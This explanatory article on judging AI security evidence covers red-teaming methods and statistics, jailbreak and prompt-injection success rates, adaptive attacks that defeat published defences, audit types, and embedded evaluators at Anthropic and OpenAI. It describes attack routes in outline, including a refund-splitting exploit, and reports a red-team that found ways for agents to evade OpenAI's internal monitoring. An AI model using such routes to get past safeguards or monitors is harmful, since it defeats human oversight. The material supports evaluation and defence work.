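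For the retailer, the Zero Energy result changes the rating of its internet-facing servers more than that of its refund assistant. Suppose those servers have ten serious flaws a year, each stays open for 14 days, and on any day there is a 0.01% chance that someone uses a given flaw to break in. If a break-in costs $500,000, the expected annual loss is:

10 × 14 × 0.0001 × $500,000 = $7,000

Suppose researchers disclose twice as many flaws and cheaper attacks triple the daily chance. The expected loss rises to $42,000 (20 × 14 × 0.0003 × $500,000). The NCSC advises patching internet-facing systems within hours. If the retailer patched within a day, the expected loss would fall to $3,000, less than before the news. The real saving would be smaller because attackers often strike soon after a patch reveals a flaw, but the retailer can control how fast it patches, unlike the quality of the attackers'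 models.

The refund assistant's $200 limit still holds, but attackers now have better models, so the retailer should rerun its test before changing the 5% success rate. It should also record the reason for each change. If a company had raised its ransomware rating because of the MIT paper and recorded that reason, it would have known to reconsider that rating when MIT withdrew the paper.

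## What does a red-teaming result show?

The retailer's loss estimates all depend on the 5% success rate from its test of the refund assistant, so the retailer needs to know how reliable that figure is. Red-teaming means testing a system by attacking it or trying to make it fail, under agreed rules. *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta, 2025) traces the name to a Prussian war game of the early 19th century in which red pieces represented the enemy.

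One successful attack proves that a failure is possible. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, call this use of red-teaming an "existence proof". The percentage of attacks that succeed is a stronger claim, and it depends on choices the testers make at every stage.

### From scope to retest

The team first agrees on what to test, including the version of the system and which safeguards are on. For the retailer, that is a copy of the refund assistant with its mailbox, customer records and refund tool, connected to a dummy payment service. Testing only the rented model would miss flaws elsewhere in the system. *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (Bullwinkel, Minnich and colleagues, 2025) draws on more than 80 operations by Microsoft's red team. In one, the testers found a flaw outside the model in an AI service that processes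 videos, where a malicious file could reach internal resources through an outdated component.

The team then chooses the harms it will try to cause. Bullwinkel and colleagues advise starting from the harm and working backwards to the attacks that could cause it, because this makes a useful finding more likely. For each finding, they record the system, the actor, the techniques, the weakness and the impact. The actor does not have to be hostile. Microsoft's testers have played users in distress to see how a chatbot responds, and the retailer's testers could play an honest customer who has misread the returns policy.

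The team also has to decide what its imaginary attacker can see and do. Natanzi and Tang distinguish several kinds of attacker, including one who can only send prompts, one who sends many prompts and learns from the replies, one who controls documents the system will read, and an insider. The retailer mainly fears a stranger who sends emails and sees the answers. Testers who can also read the assistant's instructions and logs will probably find more flaws in a week, but their success rate applies to an attacker who knows more than that stranger.

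The team should define what counts as a successful attack before the first attempt. "The refund tool pays a claim that the policy excludes" is a better criterion than "The assistant behaves inappropriately", because a program can check the first against the payment log, while two testers could apply the second differently to the same reply. The definition must also cover near misses, such as an improper refund that the assistant requests but the tool rejects.

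A red-teaming write-up should state how many attempts the testers made, how many different attacks those included, and whether testers could revise an attack after seeing the reply. A person, a program or another language model judges each result. The team then rates each kind of success by the harm it would do, since ten improper $20 refunds matter less than one leaked customer file.

Finally, somebody fixes the flaws and the team tests again. The retest should include the old attacks, new ones aimed at the fix, and ordinary emails to check that honest customers still get their refunds. Bullwinkel and colleagues recommend several such rounds, because a fix can introduce a new problem.

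### Experts, programs and crowds

A skilled tester can combine several weaknesses into one attack. In another Microsoft operation, the testers learned the names of a system's internal functions, got it to write a script that used them, and ran the script to take private user data. They wrote their prompts by hand. Bullwinkel and colleagues found that simple methods often work as well as mathematical searches for adversarial text, which usually require full access to the model. Experts can also recognise a harm that nobody has listed yet.

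Expert red-teamers work slowly, and one who makes 100 attempts will probably not see a failure that occurs once in 1,000. They also have blind spots. *Security practices in AI development* (2025) points out that repeating a test does not necessarily widen its coverage if the organisers assemble the team in the same way.

In automated red-teaming, one model typically writes and revises attacks while another judges the results. Microsoft's free toolkit PyRIT supports this and can also repeat an attack many times to estimate how often it works. *The Automation Advantage in AI Red Teaming* (2025) found that automated attacks succeeded more often than manual ones on most of the challenges compared. Automated attacks did best at systematic searching, while people sometimes did better on challenges that required creative reasoning.

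An automated attacker pursues only the goals its operators set and learns from its judge's feedback, so it can miss any harm the judge does not detect. According to Bullwinkel and colleagues, model judges handle simple questions well, such as whether a reply contains hate speech. They are less reliable in medicine or cybersecurity, where Microsoft has relied on human specialists.

*The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) tested 29 prompt injection scenarios with an automated search and with a public competition, which brought in hundreds of people with different habits. In every scenario, at least one person succeeded, while the search succeeded in 69% of scenarios, with up to 800 queries per scenario. Of the three people who tried all 29, the best succeeded in 75%, and the search outperformed the other two.

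The crowd may have achieved its perfect score more because of its size than because of human ingenuity, since hundreds of people tried and the program ran only once per scenario. Automated attackers have also improved since then, as the 2026 results of Kurakin and colleagues show, so this comparison is weak evidence that people still have the advantage.

Crowdsourced testers tend to attack where it is easiest to succeed. *Red-Teaming for Generative AI* (Feffer, Sinha and colleagues, 2024), a study of six well-known tests and the research literature, describes testers with limited time who kept attacking the same area because it easily produced harmful output. Crowdsourced testers typically had 30 to 50 minutes per task, whereas two of the developers' tests lasted six or seven months. Competitions also use invented scenarios, so none would find the coding mistake that lets the retailer's assistant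 split a $600 claim into three refunds. The retailer would probably do best to run a large number of automated test emails and then pay an expert to spend a few days testing the whole system.

### What a rate implies

As the example of a filter that stops 95% of attacks showed, a small success rate adds up over repeated attempts. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability p, the chance of at least one success in n attempts is:

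P(at least one success) = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

With a 2% success rate and 50 attempts, that is 1 − 0.98⁵⁰, or about 64%.

The true success rate may be above zero even if every attack in a red-teaming test fails. If the rate were 1%, 300 attempts would all fail about 5% of the time (0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05), so the 95% upper bound after 300 failures is about 1%. At that rate, an attacker who makes 200 attempts has an 87% chance of succeeding at least once (1 − 0.99²⁰⁰). A test with no successful attacks is also weaker evidence of security if the model recognises the test, which Bengio and colleagues warn is becoming more common.

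These formulas assume that attempts are independent, which is often not true in practice. Suppose testers send 100 different emails, of which two would work every time and 98 never would. The average success rate is 2%, but an attacker who picks one of the 100 at random and sends it 50 times still has only a 2% chance of success, not the 64% the formula predicts. An attacker who reads each reply and improves the next email may do much better than the formula predicts.

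The same problem affects the upper bound. If the 300 attempts consisted of ten wordings sent 30 times each, and each wording either always works or never does, the testers have tried only ten attacks. The 95% upper bound on the share of wordings that work is then about 26% (1 − 0.05^(1/10)), and even that applies only to the kinds of wording the testers sampled from.

An average success rate doesn't show how the chance of success varies between requests. Chouldechova and colleagues sent 100 harmful requests to two older Llama models at different settings of temperature, which controls how randomly a model chooses each token. The success rate for a single response stayed around 20% except at the highest temperatures. But the share of requests that succeeded at least once in 49 tries rose with temperature, because more requests went from almost no chance of success to a small one.

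### When the judge is wrong

Suppose the retailer's 5% came from 1,000 hostile emails, with a language model as judge. The retailer has checked the judge on examples labelled by staff, and knows that it flags 90% of real successes but also 3% of failures. Chouldechova and colleagues give the general relationship, which in this case is:

observed rate = 0.90 × true rate + 0.03 × (1 − true rate)

Solving for the true rate gives:

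true rate = (0.05 − 0.03) ÷ (0.90 − 0.03) ≈ 2.3%

Of the 50 emails that the judge counted as successes, only about 21 really succeeded.

When successes are rare, a small error in the judge's assumed false-positive rate can greatly change the corrected result. If the judge wrongly flags 4% of failures instead of 3%, the true success rate is 1.2%, and if it wrongly flags 2%, the true rate is 3.4%. The retailer would learn more by having staff read the 50 flagged cases and a sample of the rest. For refunds, it can avoid most of the problem by checking the payment log.

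Repeated attempts make at least one false positive more likely. If a judge mislabels 3% of failed attacks as successes, and its errors are independent, there is a 78% chance (1 − 0.97⁵⁰) that it will report at least one success in 50 attempts against a system that never fails.

A false positive rate of 3% would be good for an automated judge of jailbreaks. *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* (Mu, 2026) compared six such judges with human labels, and the best had false positive rates of 3.9% on one dataset and 5.8% on the other. If a judge counted 5.8% of failed attacks as successes, a system that resisted every attack would still score worse than the retailer's 5%. The retailer's judge may have an easier task, though, because the dataset with the 3.9% rate left out plain refusals and kept the ambiguous answers.

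A judge can have high overall accuracy and still make these errors. Another judge in Mu's comparison agreed with the human labels 85.5% of the time, but about a third of the responses it called successes were failures. Mu's figures imply that it would report a success rate of about 26%, compared with 22% from the human labels. The two rates are close only because the judge also missed some real successes. With both kinds of error, its list of successful attacks would be a poor guide to what needs fixing.

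The choice of judge can even reverse a ranking. Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, tried eight kinds of jailbreak on three small open models, two of them several years old, with 50 harmful requests. They used three judges. The first is a keyword judge, which counts a reply as a success unless it contains a listed refusal phrase. The second is a classifier trained on people's preferences between answers. The third is a language model that scores how specific and convincing an answer is. The table shows average success rates for four of the attacks.

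| Attack | Keyword judge | Classifier | Language model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Translation into less common languages | 96.0% | 62.7% | 2.7% |
| Repeated rewriting of the request | 88.0% | 15.3% | 22.7% |
| Nested fictional scenes | 66.0% | 0% | 37.3% |
| Persuasion techniques | 62.0% | 6.7% | 52.7% |

Translation was the most successful of the eight attacks according to the keyword judge and the least successful according to the language model judge. Nguyen and colleagues read 50 of one model's responses to the translation attack and found that 31 only translated the request back into English. Such a reply contains no refusal, but it doesn't help anyone do harm. The researchers had no human labels for the full set of responses, so they could not calculate each judge's error rate.

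### Why rates from different studies are hard to compare

Chouldechova and colleagues point out that the "attack success rate" in many jailbreak studies is the share of harmful requests that get an answer in at least one of several attempts, rather than the share of attempts that succeed. In one study they examined, a new method scored 89% and an established one 31%, but the new method had 392 responses per request in which to succeed and the established one had only one. A request with a 1% chance of success per response would succeed at least once in 392 responses about 98% of the time, so the two scores don't show which method is better.

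Repeating a request many times can work nearly as well as an elaborate jailbreak. Chouldechova and colleagues sent 160 published requests to an older Llama model 50 times each, using no jailbreak and a very high temperature. The model complied at least once with 83% of the requests. In the study that published them, the best jailbreak scored 88% on the same model, though with a different judge.

Nguyen and colleagues found something similar at an ordinary sampling temperature. When they sent each of 50 requests to an older Llama model once, their language model judge found no harmful answers. When they sent each request 100 times, the judge found at least one harmful answer to half of the requests. Some of those may be false positives, since the judge had far more chances to make a mistake.

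Public competitions also use different denominators to calculate success rates. In Gray Swan's second competition, 8,648 attacks succeeded. Dziemian and colleagues divide this by all 271,588 attempts, which gives 3.2%. Participants requested a verdict on only 67,634 of those attempts, and using that denominator gives 12.8%. For the first competition, *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* reports a success rate of 12.7% per user session, but the rate per attempt was about 3.4%. The fourfold drop in the headline rate between the two competitions, from 12.7% to 3.2%, is mostly due to the change of denominator.

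Attackers' effort also varies. In a competition that Nasr and colleagues ran, 9.3% of submissions succeeded against one Gemini model and 23.8% succeeded against the same model behind a filter. A filter that only blocks text can hardly help an attacker, so the difference probably comes from who attacked and how hard they tried. Dziemian and colleagues cite uneven effort as one reason not to treat their own attack success rates as measures of security in real deployments.

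Some test questions don't measure what their authors intend. One set of 160 supposedly harmful requests included a question about how subscriptions to adult websites work. Chouldechova and colleagues judged that answering would clearly break OpenAI's policy for only one of the set's ten requests about political activities. A model can get a bad safety score on such a test by answering harmless questions.

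Using the same judge for two systems does not guarantee a fair comparison. Chouldechova and colleagues give an example in which attacks succeed half the time against both systems and the judge labels 80% of each system's responses correctly. The measured attack success rate is still 46% for one system and 60% for the other, because the judge's error rates differ between them. On the first system, it detects 76% of successful attacks and wrongly counts 16% of failed attacks as successes. On the second, those rates are 90% and 30%.

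If one supplier quotes the retailer a success rate of 1% and another quotes 40%, their models could be equally robust, because a 1% chance per attempt becomes about 40% over 50 attempts. To compare the figures, the retailer would need to know the attackers' goals and access, the number of attempts and the judge's errors. Testing both models itself is probably easier than getting all of that from the suppliers.

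### Defences that pass a fixed test

Many developers test a defence against a fixed collection of known attacks. This requires few resources and is repeatable, so it is a good way to notice when an update has broken something. But a defence that blocks these attacks may not block others. In *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025), Google explains that hand-written attacks cover too narrow a range, so a model trained on them may fail against new ones even in a familiar situation.

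Nasr and colleagues adapted their attacks to each of 12 published defences, most of which had originally reported attack success rates near zero. The adapted attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the defences. One of the 12 marks trusted text, and another repeats the user's request after the untrusted material. Against these two, a fixed set of attacks had success rates as low as 1%, but adapted attacks succeeded more than 95% of the time.

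Nasr and colleagues assumed an attacker with plenty of computing power. A thief who wants a $200 refund may give up sooner, but the attacks often required little persistence. When Gemini 2.5 Pro used either of those two defences, the automated search typically found a working attack after 14 queries.

Newer evidence shows a similar but smaller effect. *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026) reports that adaptive attacks had success rates of up to 50% against the defences that performed best on fixed attacks. The fixed test covered 420 cases, while the adaptive test covered 40 from a subset already known to be vulnerable, so some of the gap is due to how the cases were selected.

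A test of a defence should also measure how much the defence interferes with ordinary tasks. Nasr and colleagues found that one filter cut the share of ordinary tasks that Gemini 2.5 Pro completed from 74% to 39%, and adapted attacks still succeeded 71% of the time. The retailer can keep its 1,000 emails for checking updates, but before it relies on a new filter, it should commission fresh attacks and also test the filter on plenty of honest complaints.

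### The charge of security theatre

Feffer and colleagues argue that presenting red-teaming as a remedy for every possible risk comes close to security theatre, a measure that makes people feel safer without making them much safer. But in all six cases they examined, red-teaming found harmful behaviour that more systematic methods seemed to have missed.

Feffer and colleagues criticise what happened after the tests in their six cases, which included tests of models from Microsoft, OpenAI, DeepMind and Anthropic. Every test found problems, and none led to a decision not to release the model. Only half of the organisers published specific examples of the harmful behaviour. No standard required them to report what they had left untested, and outsiders often could not tell whether anyone had fixed the problems. Feffer and colleagues also suspect that a company's own testers may never recommend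 blocking a release, while outside testers who would recommend it often lack the power to enforce it.

A review of 104 research papers found a similar imbalance. Of these, 69 dealt only with harms whose definition or seriousness people dispute, such as hate speech, and 19 dealt only with harms that nearly everyone rejects, such as leaking private information. A leak of customer records is one of the retailer's most serious risks, so the literature has concentrated on problems that matter less to the retailer.

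*Security practices in AI development* describes red-teaming as something companies point to whenever people raise concerns about generative AI, to show that they are already acting.

Practitioners accept some of the criticism of red-teaming. *Ask What Your Country Can Do For You* (2025) describes it as "not a silver bullet" and supports large public tests run by third parties. Majumdar and colleagues write that red-teaming becomes "merely a performative exercise" unless the organisation tracks the findings, fixes them in order of risk and verifies the fixes. Bullwinkel and colleagues answer the sceptics by setting a more modest aim. They argue that no test can guarantee security, but that repeated testing and fixing can make an attack cost more than it is worth, as when stealing a $200 refund would take $500 worth of effort.

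The six cases are from 2023 or earlier, and Feffer and colleagues could judge only what the companies had disclosed. Developers have since shown that a bad result can stop a release. OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra after its safety tests, though it is unclear how much red-teaming contributed to that decision. The field has been slower to develop standards. *Effective Automation to Support the Human Infrastructure in AI Red Teaming* (2025) notes that there is still no agreed definition of success, and the disagreements between judges in 2026 suggest this has not changed much.

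The charge is fair against a supplier that mentions red-teaming but won't describe the scope, the attempts or the fixes, but much less fair when a test leads to a change in the system. Suppose the retailer's testers get the assistant to split a large claim into several small refunds, and a developer then makes the refund tool add up all payments on a claim. This closes a route to improper payments, even if the testers don't know how often the attack would have worked.

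## What can an audit establish?

When the retailer's developer blocks a way to get improper refunds, the retailer's insurer has only the retailer's word that the fix works. For more evidence, the insurer can ask for an audit, which is an examination against stated criteria by someone with a defined degree of independence and access. Companies use "audit" for very different kinds of work, so "it passed an audit" means little unless the insurer knows which kind was done.

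### Four kinds of audit

| Audit | Criteria | Evidence and access | Frequency | What a pass leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Certification of a management system (ISO/IEC 42001) | Does the organisation have a working process for managing AI? | Policies, records, interviews | Three-year certificate, yearly checks | Whether a particular system resists attack |
| Assessment against technical controls (AIUC-1) | Does an agent have the listed safeguards, and do they work? | Configuration, logs, test results | Yearly certificate, quarterly tests | Flaws peculiar to the business, and recent changes |
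| Penetration test of one deployment | Can testers reach the agreed goals? | A working copy, sometimes with code and logs | Once, ideally again after big changes | Anything outside the scope |
| Outside evaluation of a developer's model | Often the developer's own claims about risk | Anything from outputs to internal documents and weights | Around a release or risk report, occasionally for months | How the model behaves in a customer's system |

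ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard published in December 2023, covers how an organisation manages its AI work. The organisation must set a policy, assign responsibilities, assess risks, audit itself and correct the problems it finds. An annex lists 38 controls, and an organisation can leave some out if it justifies the omission. The standard sets no maximum attack success rate. A single limit would be hard to set because organisations as different as hospitals and shops can get the same certificate.

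AIUC-1 is narrower and more technical. It comes from a start-up, the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, and covers agents. Auditors check safeguards against problems such as prompt injection, leaked data and unsafe tool calls. The start-up also arranges insurance for agents, so it has a reason to use tests that predict losses. But it also gains from certifying many customers, which could favor easier tests.

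### Auditing the refund assistant

An ISO/IEC 42001 auditor would ask the retailer for its risk assessment of the refund assistant, the name of the person responsible for the $200 limit, and records of what staff did after the last bad refund. These questions are useful because a company that can't answer them will probably be slow to notice fraud. But the retailer could answer them all well while the assistant was splitting $600 claims into three payments. The auditor might not even look closely at the assistant. If the retailer has 12 AI tools and the auditor picks three at random to examine in detail, there is a one in four chance that the assistant is among them.

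An AIUC-1 assessment would examine the assistant itself. The auditor would check that the refund tool enforces its limit in code and that the logs record each tool call, and would review the results of simulated attacks. The assessment would probably reveal that the assistant is vulnerable to instructions injected through emails. It might still miss the split claims, because a general list of controls doesn't include the retailer's own refund policy, which splitting a claim violates.

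Audits also do not cover changes made between tests. If the retailer replaces its model at a random moment between quarterly tests, the next test will be about 45 days away on average. At 10,000 emails a month, the new model will handle about 15,000 emails before that test, under a certificate based on tests of the old model.

Penetration testers with a working copy of the system and the refund policy have the best chance of finding the split claims, because they try to obtain money they are not owed. Their report covers one version of the system in one week, so it can't establish that staff read approval requests carefully in a busy December. The ISO auditor's interviews and records might give some indication of that.

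If the retailer can afford only one of these, it should buy the penetration test, because that is most likely to find a problem the retailer can fix the same day. A certificate makes more sense once customers or insurers ask for one.

An outside evaluation of the rented model would help the retailer choose a supplier, but it would not cover the refund tool or the mailbox. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports remarks about agents that Irene Solaiman, chief policy officer at Hugging Face, made at a conference in October. She said that an evaluator who tests only a model may miss the effect of the software around it, and that better software could let a weaker model outperform a stronger one.

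### What auditors can see

Much of the current argument about access goes back to *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (2024), by Casper, Ezell and colleagues. Black-box access means auditors can only send inputs and read outputs. Casper and colleagues argued that auditors who also have a model's weights can run stronger attacks, examine the model's internals, and train it further to check for hidden abilities. They also wanted auditors to see documents, code, data and the developer's own test results, which help auditors decide where to look.

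For the refund assistant, each kind of access would reveal different flaws. An auditor who sees only outputs has to think of splitting a claim into several payments before testing for it. One who can read the refund tool's code may notice within minutes that the limit applies to each payment rather than each claim. Logs would show whether anyone has already split a claim this way. Internal documents might include a complaint about the flaw from someone on the payments team, and a manager's decision to put off fixing it until spring.

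Access to the weights helps auditors most with problems inside the model, such as a backdoor. Suppose a model misbehaves only when it reads a particular sequence of four words from a vocabulary of 10,000. There are 10¹⁶ such sequences, so nobody will find the right one by trying them in emails. With the weights, auditors can search for inputs that have unusual effects inside the model, although no known method is sure to succeed. The retailer rents its model and has no weights to share. Its auditors would gain far more from the configuration and logs, which the retailer can provide right away.

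In reply to the concern that deep access may leak secrets, Casper and colleagues argued that auditors can work with a model's weights without taking a copy, for example on the developer's premises or through a restricted connection. Developers have recently begun to give outsiders access on roughly these terms.

When testers get access also matters. Outside testers traditionally received a finished model shortly before release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that such tests could not have caught the Hugging Face breach, which arose much earlier in development. Apollo, which tests models for deceptive behaviour, wants evaluators to have the same access as employees. It stood to gain work from this, but the timing of the breach supports its argument.

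Documents alone can change an outsider's conclusions. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced models, reviewed Anthropic's February 2026 risk report. According to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, it received five passages missing from the public version, a draft internal review and answers to more than two dozen questions.

Anthropic's August 2026 risk report shows what a reader who sees only the public version can miss. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares the public and private versions. In the public version, Anthropic stated that AI was making its research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of ...". In the private version, it put its central estimate just below two, considered that estimate more likely too high than too low, and added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated a factor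 of 1.97 from one of the private indicators. The public sentence conveyed more confidence than Anthropic had, although nothing in it was false.

### METR at Anthropic

On 15 October 2026, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a METR team was getting employee-like access. The Japanese journalist 春夏冬 (2026) describes the terms in *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず*. Six METR employees have company equipment, desks, and roughly the same access as Anthropic's own risk assessors. Anthropic withholds a few kinds of information, including customer data, legally privileged material and the architecture of its models. It says it withholds the architecture because the evaluators also work with competitors.

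Anthropic cannot veto what the METR team publishes, but it can require redactions in categories fixed in advance, and it decides what falls into them. METR is allowed to say publicly what access it had. Anthropic's other evaluators are on lower tiers, and those on the lowest tier need Anthropic's approval to publish anything.

Two rounds of METR reviews give some idea of how audit terms work in practice. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) was written under older terms that let Anthropic veto or redact anything. Anthropic redacted nothing, and the reviewers changed none of their conclusions. They agreed that the risk of catastrophe from misbehaving models was low but, as 春夏冬 reports, attributed this mainly to the models' limited abilities and not to Anthropic's safeguards. They also doubted that Anthropic's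 method would have reliably detected a high risk.

Anthropic used its redaction rights much more heavily on METR's study of how far AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic's stated aim was to remove confidential information that could help other developers go faster. For this assessment, it could redact any non-public information, not just the fixed categories it had announced three weeks earlier.

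METR could still publish its overall conclusions and describe what was missing. In its companion *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the models of mid-July posed a low risk of catastrophe but thought they might already have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. Outsiders therefore learned of a disagreement that Anthropic had no commercial reason to advertise, though they have to take METR's word for most of the reasons behind it.

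### Four assessors at OpenAI

OpenAI's earlier terms for outside assessors were stricter. *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (OpenAI, 2025) explains that the company reviewed and approved assessors' publications, and its sample contract treated results from unreleased models as confidential. In September 2026, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised evaluators "employee-like access". *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reported that the company also wanted time to fix problems before assessors published them.

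On 16 November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named four organisations. The table draws on the assessors' own announcements and on Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026), which quotes the terms at length.

| Assessor | What it examines | Notable terms |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models try to subvert their developers' control, and whether anyone would notice | Six people for four months; two public reports |
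| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest training run of its kind | Sets its own priorities within that run |
| Transluce, a nonprofit laboratory | How well OpenAI's tests detect deception and similar behaviour | Six weeks; no payment |
| Goodfire, which studies models' internal workings | Problems that show up inside models during training | Main readers are OpenAI's own researchers |

Under the agreement described in Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential information, including evidence for Apollo's conclusions, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can publish what an employee tells it only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm it, Apollo may say so. The paper calls the right to explain such limits an essential part of the agreement.

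Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a more serious restriction. Transluce will examine at least one model that OpenAI uses only internally, but it cannot publish results about such models. The public would therefore learn least about the stage of development at which the Hugging Face breach occurred. The full findings will go to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. Transluce says its access is not comparable to an employee's.

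Outside researchers made the same complaint about the programme as a whole. In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, said that no assessor could read OpenAI's internal messages and that only two seemed free to talk to employees. Apollo has to involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation with an employee OpenAI hasn't approved in advance. OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded assessments exist yet, that assessors can ask to speak to more people, and that it expects to deepen its relationships with them.

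The criticism is fair if the standard is Altman's promise. But the assessors have gained a good deal compared with the 2025 terms, most importantly the right to tell readers when a redaction has weakened a report.

### How independent are the assessors?

An auditor can lose independence through money, friendship or fear of losing access. Anthropic defines an independent evaluator as one that holds no shares in the company and does not depend on it financially or operationally. METR and other nonprofits are discussing paying for part of the work themselves. But Anthropic pays the consulting firm Accenture directly for its evaluations, because the pooled or public funding it would prefer doesn't exist yet. Transluce accepts no fee from OpenAI, though OpenAI covers its computing costs and approves the staff Transluce sends.

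Goodfire's position is harder to classify. Mowshowitz relays a report that OpenAI considered buying the company for more than $5 billion and Goodfire turned the offer down. That refusal counts in its favour, but Mowshowitz still thinks the arrangement looks a lot like contract work. The work may still be valuable, provided nobody presents it as an audit.

Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR is not a meaningful check because it is too small, is too close to Anthropic, and has no authority that Anthropic cannot revoke. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to people at AI companies and that it shares a building with some of them. Gyges argues that an accountant with comparable ties might have to step aside.

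Gyges wrote this a month before Anthropic published its terms. The loss of the veto partly answers the objection. METR's public disagreements with Anthropic are also some evidence that friendship hasn't stopped it from criticizing the company, though this evidence is limited because METR accepted the headline finding of low risk each time. The point about authority still holds, because Anthropic invited METR voluntarily, whereas a bank cannot refuse government examiners.

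### What companies must do, and what they have promised

Article 15 of the EU AI Act requires "high-risk" AI systems to have an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. The Act mentions poisoned training data, inputs designed to make a model err, and attacks on confidentiality. This duty was due to apply from 2 August 2026, but EU lawmakers agreed that year to postpone it to 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as hiring and credit scoring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products already covered by EU safety rules.

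An assistant that handles small refunds is probably not high-risk under the Act, although one that decides who can buy on credit might be. Even for most of the high-risk uses the Act lists, the company that supplies the system can assess its own compliance, so the Act imposes a security duty but rarely requires an outside auditor.

In the United States, developers have made the corresponding promises voluntarily. In the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, signed in September 2026, companies pledged to work with independent auditors or evaluators. Anthropic signed it a few weeks before letting METR's team in, and OpenAI presents its four assessors as a way of keeping its commitments under the Accord, according to Mowshowitz.

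Developers are choosing their evaluators before the industry has common standards for the work. This illustrates a worry in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026) that talk of "verifying" and "auditing" is premature, because there are no settled methods for measuring whether a model might try to escape human control. Developers also rarely make claims precise enough for an outsider to prove false.

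An auditor can check whether OpenAI monitors every training run, because the answer is yes or no. Whether the risk is low is a judgement, so an auditor who agrees that it is low is giving a second opinion. Under the stricter definition of an audit, much of METR's and Apollo's work is closer to research. This makes the redactions a bigger problem, because readers who can't see the evidence can rely on an auditor's verdict only if they know and accept the auditor's method.

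### Trust that nobody has earned

A certificate can mislead even if everything on it is true. A buyer who sees ISO/IEC 42001 on a supplier's website may conclude that the product resists attacks, even though the auditor never examined that. A famous assessor's name can also mislead, because a company can truthfully say "METR reviewed our risk report" even if METR doubted the report's methods.

No experiment seems to have tested whether AI certificates make buyers careless, but older evidence from websites suggests that certificates can mislead them. *Adverse Selection in Online "Trust" Certifications* (Benjamin Edelman, 2011) found that sites displaying a privacy seal from TRUSTe, then the best-known issuer, were more than twice as likely to be untrustworthy as sites without it. TRUSTe checked applicants only lightly, so the seal was easy to get and most attractive to sites that needed help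 appearing trustworthy. A competing seal with somewhat stricter requirements was some evidence that a site could be trusted. It would therefore help a buyer to know how often applicants for a certificate fail.

An audit that misses many flaws can still roughly halve a buyer's risk compared with self-assessment. Suppose, for illustration, that 20 of every 100 suppliers have a serious flaw. An audit that catches 60% of the flawed suppliers and passes all the sound ones lets through 8 flawed and 80 sound, so about 9% of those that pass are flawed. If self-assessment catches only 5% of the flawed suppliers, 19 of them pass alongside the 80 sound ones, and about 19% of those that pass are flawed.

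The gain disappears if the certificate replaces a better check. If a buyer's own test catches 70% of flawed suppliers, 6 of the 86 suppliers that pass it would be flawed, or 7%. Dropping that test and relying on certificates would raise the share to 9%. Using both would cut it to about 3%, as long as the audit and the test don't tend to miss the same flaws.

How auditors get their work also affects what they report. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes a two-year experiment in Gujarat, India, where factories chose and paid the auditors who measured their pollution. Those auditors routinely reported emissions just below the legal limit when the true levels were higher. For a random group of factories, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund and rechecked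 some of their readings. These auditors were about 80% less likely to report that a factory complied when it did not, and the factories then polluted less.

Most AI audits share the arrangement that failed in Gujarat, though they differ from smoke measurements in many ways. The retailer would choose and pay its own certifier, as developers choose their assessors. The Gujarat result supports Anthropic's preference for pooled or public funding and suggests that random rechecks would also be worth paying for.

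The retailer can avoid misplaced trust by asking a supplier for the audit report as well as the certificate. It should check the version tested, the date, what the auditors could see, which findings remain open and whether the supplier removed anything. An insurer could ask the retailer for the same information.

The best recent argument for admitting outsiders, even on imperfect terms, is a test of the system OpenAI uses to monitor its internal agents. METR's *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems* (October 2026) describes three weeks of testing by one researcher from METR and one from Redwood Research, both safety organisations. They found several ways for an agent to avoid the system, and reported that OpenAI was not monitoring its reinforcement learning runs, a form of training by trial and error, when the test began. OpenAI may already have known about some of these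 gaps. It now monitors every such run for models at least as capable as GPT-6 Astra.
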